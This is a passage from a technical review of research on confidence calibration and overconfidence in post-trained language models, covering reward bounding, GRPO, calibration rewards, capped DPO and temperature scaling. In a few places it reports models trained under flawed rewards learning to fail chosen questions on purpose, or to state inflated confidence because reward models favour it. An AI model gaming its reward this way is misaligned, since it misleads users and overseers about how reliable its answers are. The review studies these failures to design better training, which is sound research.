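| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | none | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | move with the scores | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | upper limit only | 47.6% |
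| Score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

Some bounds clearly helped, but clipping the reward failed as completely as using the raw score. This may be because the clipping limits, though present at every step, can rise along with the scores. The advantage of a reward that levels off is less certain, because simple rescaling did nearly as well as PAR. Averaging the weights of several reward models, which doesn't bound the reward, reached 60.7%.

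Under the KL formula, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL strength of 0.01, the optimal log-ratio margin can still be as large as 100, so the bound alone constrains the policy very little. For diversity among good answers, it matters more that the reward levels off at high scores. Suppose two responses score 4 and 6 points above the reference response. At $\beta=0.05$, the raw scores would favour the second by a factor of $e^{40}$ in the odds. PAR turns the scores into 0.982 and 0.998, which reduces that factor to about 1.4.

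Fu and colleagues think extreme rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to overly aggressive updates. They credit PAR's benefit mainly to avoiding this instability, rather than to a different optimum. In support of this, PAR made less difference with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic.

### How GRPO's normalisation causes overconfidence

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards $r_i$ with each other. Its advantage estimate is

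$$\hat a_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Dividing by it gives every prompt's rewards a similar scale. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this step can make a model severely overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

They trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome that was partly random, such as the result of a biological experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the best policy states the true probability. For comparison, they used PPO, GRPO without the division, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group without dividing.

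| Algorithm | ECE, simulated data | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% |

The simulated task had 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, and a tiny model that could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. Under GRPO, the model learned to state 99% when the true probability was above one half and 1% when it was below. The gene experiments used Qwen3-4B, which predicted whether switching off one gene would strongly affect a cell. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four algorithms in both tests, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

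For example, suppose the true probability is 0.8 and a group has two responses, one stating 0.8 and the other 0.9. The bolder response's reward is 0.118 higher if the outcome is yes and 0.693 lower if it's no. On average its reward is lower by $0.2\times0.693-0.8\times0.118$, or about 0.044, so the undivided rewards favour the honest response. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the rewards into $+1$ and $-1$. The bolder response now gets $+1$ in 80% of cases and $-1$ in 20%, an average of $+0.6$. The division has removed the heavy penalty for being confidently wrong, so the average depends only on how often each response scores higher, not by how much.

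The distortion is less complete with larger groups. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that it is negligible while the model's stated probabilities are widely spread, appears once they cluster around the true value, and grows as they become more extreme. The model therefore nearly reaches the true value and then moves away from it.

A developer therefore can't determine where training will stop from the reward alone. The log reward has a finite optimum at the correct probability, but GRPO's advantage estimates move the stopping point to the most extreme value available. This result applies to tasks where the same prompt can have different outcomes. For maths problems with a fixed answer and a 0-or-1 reward, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much weight each problem gets but not which responses to it get a positive advantage.

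### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer and add a Brier term to the reward. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

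$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence earns 0.20 on average, stating 60% earns 0.36 and stating 0% earns 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore maximises its average reward by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability that it is right.

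The log loss is also proper, but it would not work here. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would earn 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in an artificial guessing task, where accuracy fell to zero with the log loss but reached 34% with the Brier score. It didn't happen on real questions, where the log loss gave only slightly worse accuracy and calibration.

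In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics problems. They used GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

| Training and test | Accuracy, ordinary reward → RLCR | ECE, ordinary reward → RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
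| Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

The improvement came mostly from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. A simpler alternative, training a separate model to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, also did fairly well. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, where it also separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did. RLCR had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, but its ECE there was still high, at above 0.2.

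RLCR sets a finite target only for the model's stated confidence. The expected reward is still linear in the probabilities of whole responses, so without a KL penalty the best policy can write the same answer every time, followed by "60%". Its stated confidence would be calibrated even though the probability of the answer's tokens would be close to 1.

#### Can a model profit from answering wrongly?

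In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards leave no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The reward has to be proper, and at zero confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Weighting the Brier term by $k$ satisfies this only up to $k=1$, the value RLCR uses. At $k=2$, an honest answer earns $2p^2-p$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. In their experiments, models trained with rewards that broke the condition sometimes learned to fail selected questions deliberately.

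*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward of 0 when confidence is 0, which may make training unstable. It proposes a reward of at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one.

Tan and colleagues also designed proper rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The expected value of each reward is highest when the model states the true probability, but the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. As with GRPO, knowing the optimum isn't enough to predict the trained model's calibration.

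Another justification for RLCR's reward starts with a user who wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least $t$. For this user, a right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong answer scores $-t$, and no answer scores 0. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that RLCR's reward equals twice the average of this score over all $t$ from 0 to 1. The reward therefore gives equal weight to every confidence threshold, whereas a medical service might care only about the highest ones. The paper's own method, RLEC, trains with explicit confidence targets.

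#### Accuracy and the range of stated confidence

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but reduced accuracy compared with ordinary GRPO on competition mathematics. They argue that the two goals conflict whenever a model is overconfident. If more confident responses are also correct more often, an update that makes confident responses rarer tends to make correct ones rarer too. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the optimum and not the updates made during training.

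Their solution applies the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The calibration target also includes the share of correct answers in the whole group, which is less noisy than one response's result. On five mathematics benchmarks, this matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Separate rewards aren't always better, though. Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation on a model already trained for accuracy, which kept the accuracy but gave an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, compared with RLCR's 0.03. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier-based reward and adds the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

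*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, the three models examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many answers were wrong. A better reward can't easily fix this, because the push on each confidence value is multiplied by how often the model states it, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation. Training therefore hardly reinforces a value that appears in one response in a thousand, however well it would score.

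Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't improve its ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The training mainly shifted probability among a few high confidence values. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, the model's success rate dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Their remedy is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values. The target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The training set has equal numbers of responses at each target value, and the model learns the reasoning only from the right ones. Starting from this model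 improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

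## Overconfidence after post-training and the effect of capping the margin

Researchers have suspected since at least 2022 that post-training makes language models overconfident. That year, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report later documented how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected the model's calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites both works as evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated and that post-training harms their calibration.

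Developers now rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of what we know about 2026 models therefore comes from outside tests of stated confidence, and the results vary a lot between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two test conditions and mildly overconfident in the harder one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 consistently underconfident, though it had the best Brier score in the test (0.103, against 0.367 for the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

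Confidence can also be informative even when its level is wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempt 87 of them. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.714, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success was given a higher chance than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

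None of these tests can isolate the effect of post-training, because outsiders can't test the same commercial models before post-training. Researchers instead use open models whose developers released the versions from before and after it.

### Confident errors before and after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. About 12,500 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The models always generated their most likely next token. Huang, Li and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95.

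The first two columns of figures below cover confident answers only. The share that was wrong follows from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
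| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because post-trained models gave two to four times as many confident answers, right and wrong. The share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, which is more informative. If a model is calibrated, at most 5% of its answers with confidence of 0.95 or more should be wrong. All five base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and agreed that 493 were real mistakes.

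The exact size of the increase in confident errors is less certain, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, the number rises from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 in the breakdown by dataset. Post-training also lowers every model's accuracy in the main comparison but raises it in the breakdown. The direction isn't in doubt, because confident errors rise about tenfold or more in every version of the figures.

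Asking the same question again doesn't expose most of these errors. When Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of Mistral's confident errors persisted. Disagreement between samples, with answers grouped by meaning, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones.

#### How much comes from the chat template?

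A post-trained model normally receives a question inside a chat template, which marks who is speaking. Huang, Li and colleagues tested three models with and without it:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template | Part of the rise that went away without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 49% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 85% |
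| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 66% |

They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. I'd expect most readers of the table to conclude something weaker.

Removing the template eliminated 50% to 85% of the rise, so the weights alone explain most of it in at most one of the three models. The comparison is also imperfect because the prompts differed. The base models' prompt included an instruction and two solved examples, while the post-trained models without the template received only the question.

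The template matters much less on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters. Post-training without the template raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and adding the template raised it by another 2.7. Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 6% to 38%, then to 42% with the template, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 6% to 8%, then to 11%. A template probably affects how a model words a free answer more than which of four letters it picks.

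#### Which stage adds the overconfidence?

The Allen Institute released a checkpoint after every stage of Tülu 3's post-training, which started from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Answers stayed at about three tokens at every stage, so the confidence figures are comparable across checkpoints. The margin in this table is the first token's logit minus the runner-up's logit, which is a different quantity from the log-ratio margin that DPO trains.

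| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.2% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Overconfidence increased at every stage, with the largest proportional increase during supervised fine-tuning and the largest absolute increase during DPO. It rose in the last stage even though the reward there was bounded, which fits the earlier point that bounding a reward doesn't bound the policy. But each stage also used different data, so these results can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the training data.

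A second sequence, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the answers also grew from about 3 tokens to between 29 and 41, and ordinary variation in phrasing lowers the average token probability of a full sentence. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore rely on the first token, whose entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then 0.70. In a reply that long, though, the first token may well be "The", and confidence in that word is little evidence of confidence in the fact.

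#### Where in the network the confidence appears

The study also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to show which token each layer would predict. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the top two tokens stayed below about 0.3 until layer 26, then grew past 4 within three layers.

This shows where the confidence appears, but not that post-training caused it. The analysis included only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, which guaranteed a large final gap. Right and wrong answers followed nearly the same path, and the base model settled on its errors at almost the same depth as the post-trained model (layer 27.9 against 28.4).

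Huang, Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones, and these reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 from layer 16 onwards. The activations therefore contain information about errors that the logit lens can't detect, which contradicts the paper's claim that the internal representations give no early warning of a confident error.

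### A cap on DPO's margin

DPO's loss keeps pushing however large the log-ratio margin $\rho$ becomes. Huang, Li and colleagues propose stopping the push at a ceiling, in a method they call bounded dynamic margin DPO (BDM-DPO):

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\min(\beta\rho,\;M_{\max})\big),\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\,e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first-token distribution and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Once $\beta\rho$ passes $M_{\max}$, the loss is flat and the pair has no further effect, so the cap is one-sided. $M_{\max}$ is lower on prompts where the reference model was unsure, on the reasoning that the model has less knowledge there to justify a wide margin.

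With the paper's main settings ($M_0=3.8$, $\gamma=1$) and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the ceiling is 3.8 at zero entropy, 3.5 at an entropy of 0.9 (about the starting model's average) and 2.8 at an entropy of 3. It hardly changes over the range that matters. It is also loose, since at $\beta=0.1$ a ceiling of 3.8 allows a log-ratio margin of 38, whereas IPO's target would be 5. By the time the margin reaches 38, DPO's push has already fallen to about 4% of its initial strength, so the cap should matter mainly in long training runs.

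That is roughly what happened. The main experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and made ten passes over 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by an AI model:

| Epoch | Accuracy, DPO / capped | Confident errors, DPO / capped | First-token margin, DPO / capped | ECE, DPO / capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% / 47.6% | 1,630 / 1,591 | 3.61 / 3.60 | 0.282 / 0.279 |
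| 2 | 47.2% / 47.6% | 1,745 / 1,605 | 3.75 / 3.68 | 0.301 / 0.285 |
| 3 | 46.8% / 47.5% | 1,890 / 1,612 | 3.92 / 3.71 | 0.324 / 0.291 |
| 5 | 45.8% / 47.5% | 2,045 / 1,610 | 4.12 / 3.74 | 0.354 / 0.298 |
| 8 | 43.8% / 47.6% | 2,409 / 1,559 | 4.38 / 3.78 | 0.391 / 0.332 |
| 10 | 42.9% / 47.6% | 2,137 / 1,480 | 4.51 / 3.77 | 0.410 / 0.363 |

At epoch 8, the capped model made 35.3% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. It also kept its accuracy, while ordinary DPO lost almost five points by epoch 10. Both runs used the same starting model, data and number of passes, so this is direct evidence that continuing to widen the margin does harm in a long DPO run and that a cap can prevent much of that harm.

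### How much does the cap achieve?

The 35% figure compares the capped model with a DPO run that had already become badly overconfident. Ordinary DPO stopped after one epoch made 1,630 confident errors with the same accuracy of 47.6%, according to the first row of the paper's table. Ten epochs of training with the cap produced only 9% fewer confident errors than that. The paper doesn't discuss early stopping as an alternative.

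After a single epoch, the benefit was small. Across four starting models, the cap reduced confident errors by 2.4% to 10.8%, or 148 errors in total. Some of these differences are close to measurement noise. Two tables report 1,630 and 1,641 errors for what looks like the same one-epoch DPO setup, and the cap removed 39 errors on that model. On another preference dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the reduction was 5.3%.

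Most of the overconfidence predated this DPO run. Mistral-7B-Instruct already made 1,615 confident errors on these questions, compared with fewer than 100 for the base model. (Some of the paper's tables label the Instruct model "base".) The capped run finished at 1,480, so it avoided adding to the overconfidence but removed very little of it.

It's unclear whether the cap stopped calibration from getting worse. In the table above, the capped model's ECE rises from 0.279 to 0.363, but the appendices give about 0.361 after one epoch and 0.357 for the starting model. If the appendix figures were computed the same way as the epoch-10 result, ECE barely changed under the cap. If the table is right, ECE rose substantially even though the token margin stayed below 3.8. Either way, the model was still badly calibrated at the end.

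With a stronger KL penalty, ordinary and capped DPO gave nearly the same result. After one epoch at $\beta=0.2$, ordinary DPO made 1,595 confident errors and capped DPO made 1,593. The gap widened to 39 at $\beta=0.1$ and 102 at $\beta=0.05$. The cap makes the outcome less sensitive to $\beta$, which is useful because a developer may not know in advance which value is safe.

There is also little evidence that the ceiling needs to depend on entropy. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO resulted in 153 confident errors, compared with 142 for a fixed ceiling and 138 for the default entropy-dependent one. The difference of four errors between the two ceilings is too small to justify the added complexity.

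The effect also varied by model. On a LLaMA-based model, confident errors rose from 102 to 132 between the first and second epochs of DPO, but only from 91 to 94 with the capped version. On Qwen3-8B, DPO caused no runaway growth in the token margin, and the capped model made about 3% more confident errors than the uncapped one.

#### The gap in the theorem

According to the paper's theorem, DPO drives the token margin to infinity on facts the model hasn't learned. The first half of the proof is the standard result that the loss always pushes $\rho$ up. The second half wrongly assumes that $\rho$ can grow only if the first token's margin over competing tokens also grows. If both responses start with the same token, that token's probability cancels out of $\rho$. DPO can also increase $\rho$ by making later tokens of the rejected response less likely.

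The test questions weren't in the preference data, so any effect on them came through shared weights. The measurements show such an effect in Mistral, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Capping $\rho$ also doesn't guarantee a cap on token confidence. Even if the token margin were held at 3.8, a token with a single rival would have a probability of 0.978, which is above the threshold for a confident error.

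Among answers with confidence of at least 0.95, sequence confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.612 in the starting model, 0.564 after ordinary DPO and 0.714 after capped DPO. This result deserves a follow-up. Better ranking would be more useful than a slightly lower ECE, because rescaling confidence can't improve ranking. However, it's odd that the capped model ranked answers better than the starting model, since a cap can only withhold updates.

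Huang, Li and colleagues also tested SimPO, whose target is unbounded despite its "target margin". After one epoch it did worse than DPO, with 1,687 confident errors and 45.4% accuracy. We therefore have evidence for one loose, one-sided cap over two unbounded losses. They didn't test IPO or a hinge loss, and we have no direct evidence on whether a two-sided target would do better.

### Other explanations for the overconfidence

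The loss is only one possible cause of overconfidence. Several groups have traced the problem to what the training rewards or to how people ask for the model's confidence, and capping the margin would leave these causes in place.

#### Reward models that favour confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added made-up confidence scores to responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Each comparison used two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the dataset marked the response as the worse of a pair. A model trained against such a reward can therefore earn more by expressing high confidence, whether or not its answer is correct.

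They tried two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores and $s$ is the stated confidence. A response one point above average gains 0.8 by stating 90%, and a response one point below average loses 0.8.

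The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama3-8B when it answered directly, without reasoning first:

| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

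Ordinary PPO improved calibration here, although Leng and colleagues state that it has the opposite effect. On Mistral-7B, calibration did get slightly worse on most datasets. The third row is better evidence for their explanation. ECE rose well above its starting level when the training prompts asked for confidence and the biased reward model scored the replies, but it fell with PPO-M, which used the same kind of prompts and a corrected reward model.

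PPO-M's correction uses the ordinary logistic loss, which has an unbounded target, and changes only the training pairs. Better data therefore improved calibration without a finite target. However, the improvement was mostly in the level of confidence. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.486, no better than guessing at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

#### Models that trust their own answers

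Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models the same answer in two ways, as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The average difference on MMLU was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

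Only one of the four options in a multiple-choice question is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the researchers presented each option in turn as the model's own answer, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When they put the options in the user's message instead, the average fell to between 135% and 243%, which is still far too high.

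This suggests a simple fix, putting the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. On average, this lowered ECE by between 10 and 26 points without retraining. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" against "the answer"), so the speaker's role may not account for the whole difference. The bias also can't explain the confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox*, because those come from the probabilities of the answer as the model generates it, before it is asked to judge anything.

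#### Preference collapse and rewards for guessing

Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse". As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise it, training on preferences leads a model to ignore alternatives that may be correct and concentrate probability on one answer. This is the closest of the rival explanations to the argument about unbounded targets, because a loss that pushes towards the preferred answer without limit would have the same effect. A cap or a finite target could plausibly help.

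Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to grading instead. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score −0.6 on average and abstaining would score higher. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring along these lines. A finite-target loss wouldn't remove the incentive to guess, because always answering would still be the best policy under the usual grading.

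### Three training methods on the same data

Comparing stages of a released model confuses the effect of the loss with the effect of the data. *Know When You're Wrong* avoids part of this problem by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmark tasks. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label among the valid ones. For mathematics and trivia, it was the probability of "Yes" when the model judged whether its own answer was correct. The training data included examples of this judgement.

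| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly the best. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That can't fully explain it, because on trivia questions without supporting documents, DPO reduced accuracy by a point and still cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.172.

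The pattern of confidence is more revealing than the averages. These are the same trivia questions, sorted into ten groups by confidence, with the two groups on either side of 50% accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy → confidence, lower group | Accuracy → confidence, higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44% → 0.46 | 64% → 0.64 |
| GRPO | 44% → 0.01 | 67% → 0.96 |
| DPO | 42% → 0.29 | 62% → 1.00 |

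GRPO turned confidence into nearly a step function at 50%. A 0-or-1 reward should produce this, since the best policy always says "Yes" if the answer is more likely right than wrong and never says it otherwise. The KL strength was only 0.001, too weak to soften the step much.

DPO's result also fits its formula. The training used $\beta=0.05$. Suppose the model can't tell a group of answers apart and 60% of them are right. DPO's optimal log-ratio margin for "Yes" over "No" is then $20\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 8, which turns even odds into odds of more than 3,000 to 1. The optimum is finite because the labels conflict, but the probability it implies is far from the correct 0.6, which is the optimum for cross-entropy on the same labels. The methods differ here because of whether the optimum is a correct probability, not whether the target is finite, since cross-entropy performed best even though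 its target is unbounded on consistent labels.

The DPO pairs were unusual, though. They involved no human preferences, and the rejected response was a random wrong label on classification and self-judgement tasks and an empty string on mathematics and trivia. Learning to prefer a correct answer to an empty string teaches a model to answer, but not how to distinguish good answers from plausible bad ones. The supervised model's training also covered the tasks and self-judgement questions in the test, an advantage that a general chat assistant lacks. This may be why the result differs so much from that of the label-smoothing experiments, where instruction tuning with ordinary cross-entropy made calibration worse.

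### Can temperature scaling repair a post-trained model?

If post-training mainly inflates logits, dividing them by a constant should correct much of the resulting overconfidence. Developers use temperature scaling for this purpose, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), although with language models they more often set the temperature by hand to control how varied the text is.

A single temperature cannot move the confidence of a yes-or-no judgement from above 0.5 to below 0.5, because it shrinks the log-odds without changing their sign. Before its extra training, Qwen3-4B had an average confidence of 0.98 in a group of trivia answers of which only 34% were right. If those answers all start above 0.5, no temperature could bring the group's average confidence down to 34%. Platt scaling could, because it also adds an offset to the log-odds.

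The same model's ECE was 0.07 on school mathematics and 0.26 on trivia, so one temperature probably can't suit every subject here either. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that this makes temperature scaling a poor fit for general-purpose models. Their alternative, CALM, fine-tunes the model with cross-entropy while giving each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset. A second, outer step adjusts those temperatures and offsets to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions.

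Jin and colleagues report strong calibration on four aligned open models, with the clearest advantage on unfamiliar datasets. Their comparison included temperature scaling, label smoothing and the calibration-aware fine-tuning of Xiao and colleagues. As they acknowledge, raising entropy doesn't always improve calibration. It helps an overconfident model at first, but raising it too far makes the model underconfident, and the method relies on the cross-entropy step to prevent this. The method would be unsuitable for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which was already underconfident.

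Retraining also has an advantage when the aim is to sample from a specified distribution, which is a different task from judging answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning with choosing the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight, which is impossible in practice. Fine-tuning still did better on ten of the twelve models.

*Know When You're Wrong* recommends a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. This helps when a system uses the model's confidence to decide whether to look something up. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the threshold had a larger effect on how often the system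 searched, and at a threshold of 0.7 the system got 95% of the possible accuracy gain while searching for 58% of the questions.

This repair's effect on accuracy depends on the source of the training answers. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the researchers fine-tuned on the mathematics dataset's own worked solutions, but rose to 94.6% when they used correct solutions that the model had generated itself.

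## Loss of diversity after post-training

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still write the same story every time. Suppose it answers 100 factual questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right. Asked 100 times for a short story about a doctor, it writes 100 versions of one plot. When asked whether each story fits the request, it answers yes with a confidence of 0.99 and is right for about 99 of them. Its ECE is zero on both tasks, but a user who wanted several stories to choose from gets only one plot.

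*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) classifies overconfidence and loss of diversity as different kinds of miscalibration. The first is a mismatch between confidence and correctness, and the second is a range of outputs narrower than the range of valid responses. A training method can fix either one without affecting the other.

### Kinds of diversity

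Responses can differ in wording, meaning, logical content or final answer. Researchers measure lexical diversity by counting the distinct words and short phrases in a set of responses. To measure semantic diversity, they use a separate model to turn each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtract the average similarity between vectors from 1. A hundred retellings of one plot in different words would have high lexical diversity and low semantic diversity. For logical diversity, researchers use a classifier to check whether sentences from different responses imply or contradict each other. Answer-level diversity covers only the final answers.

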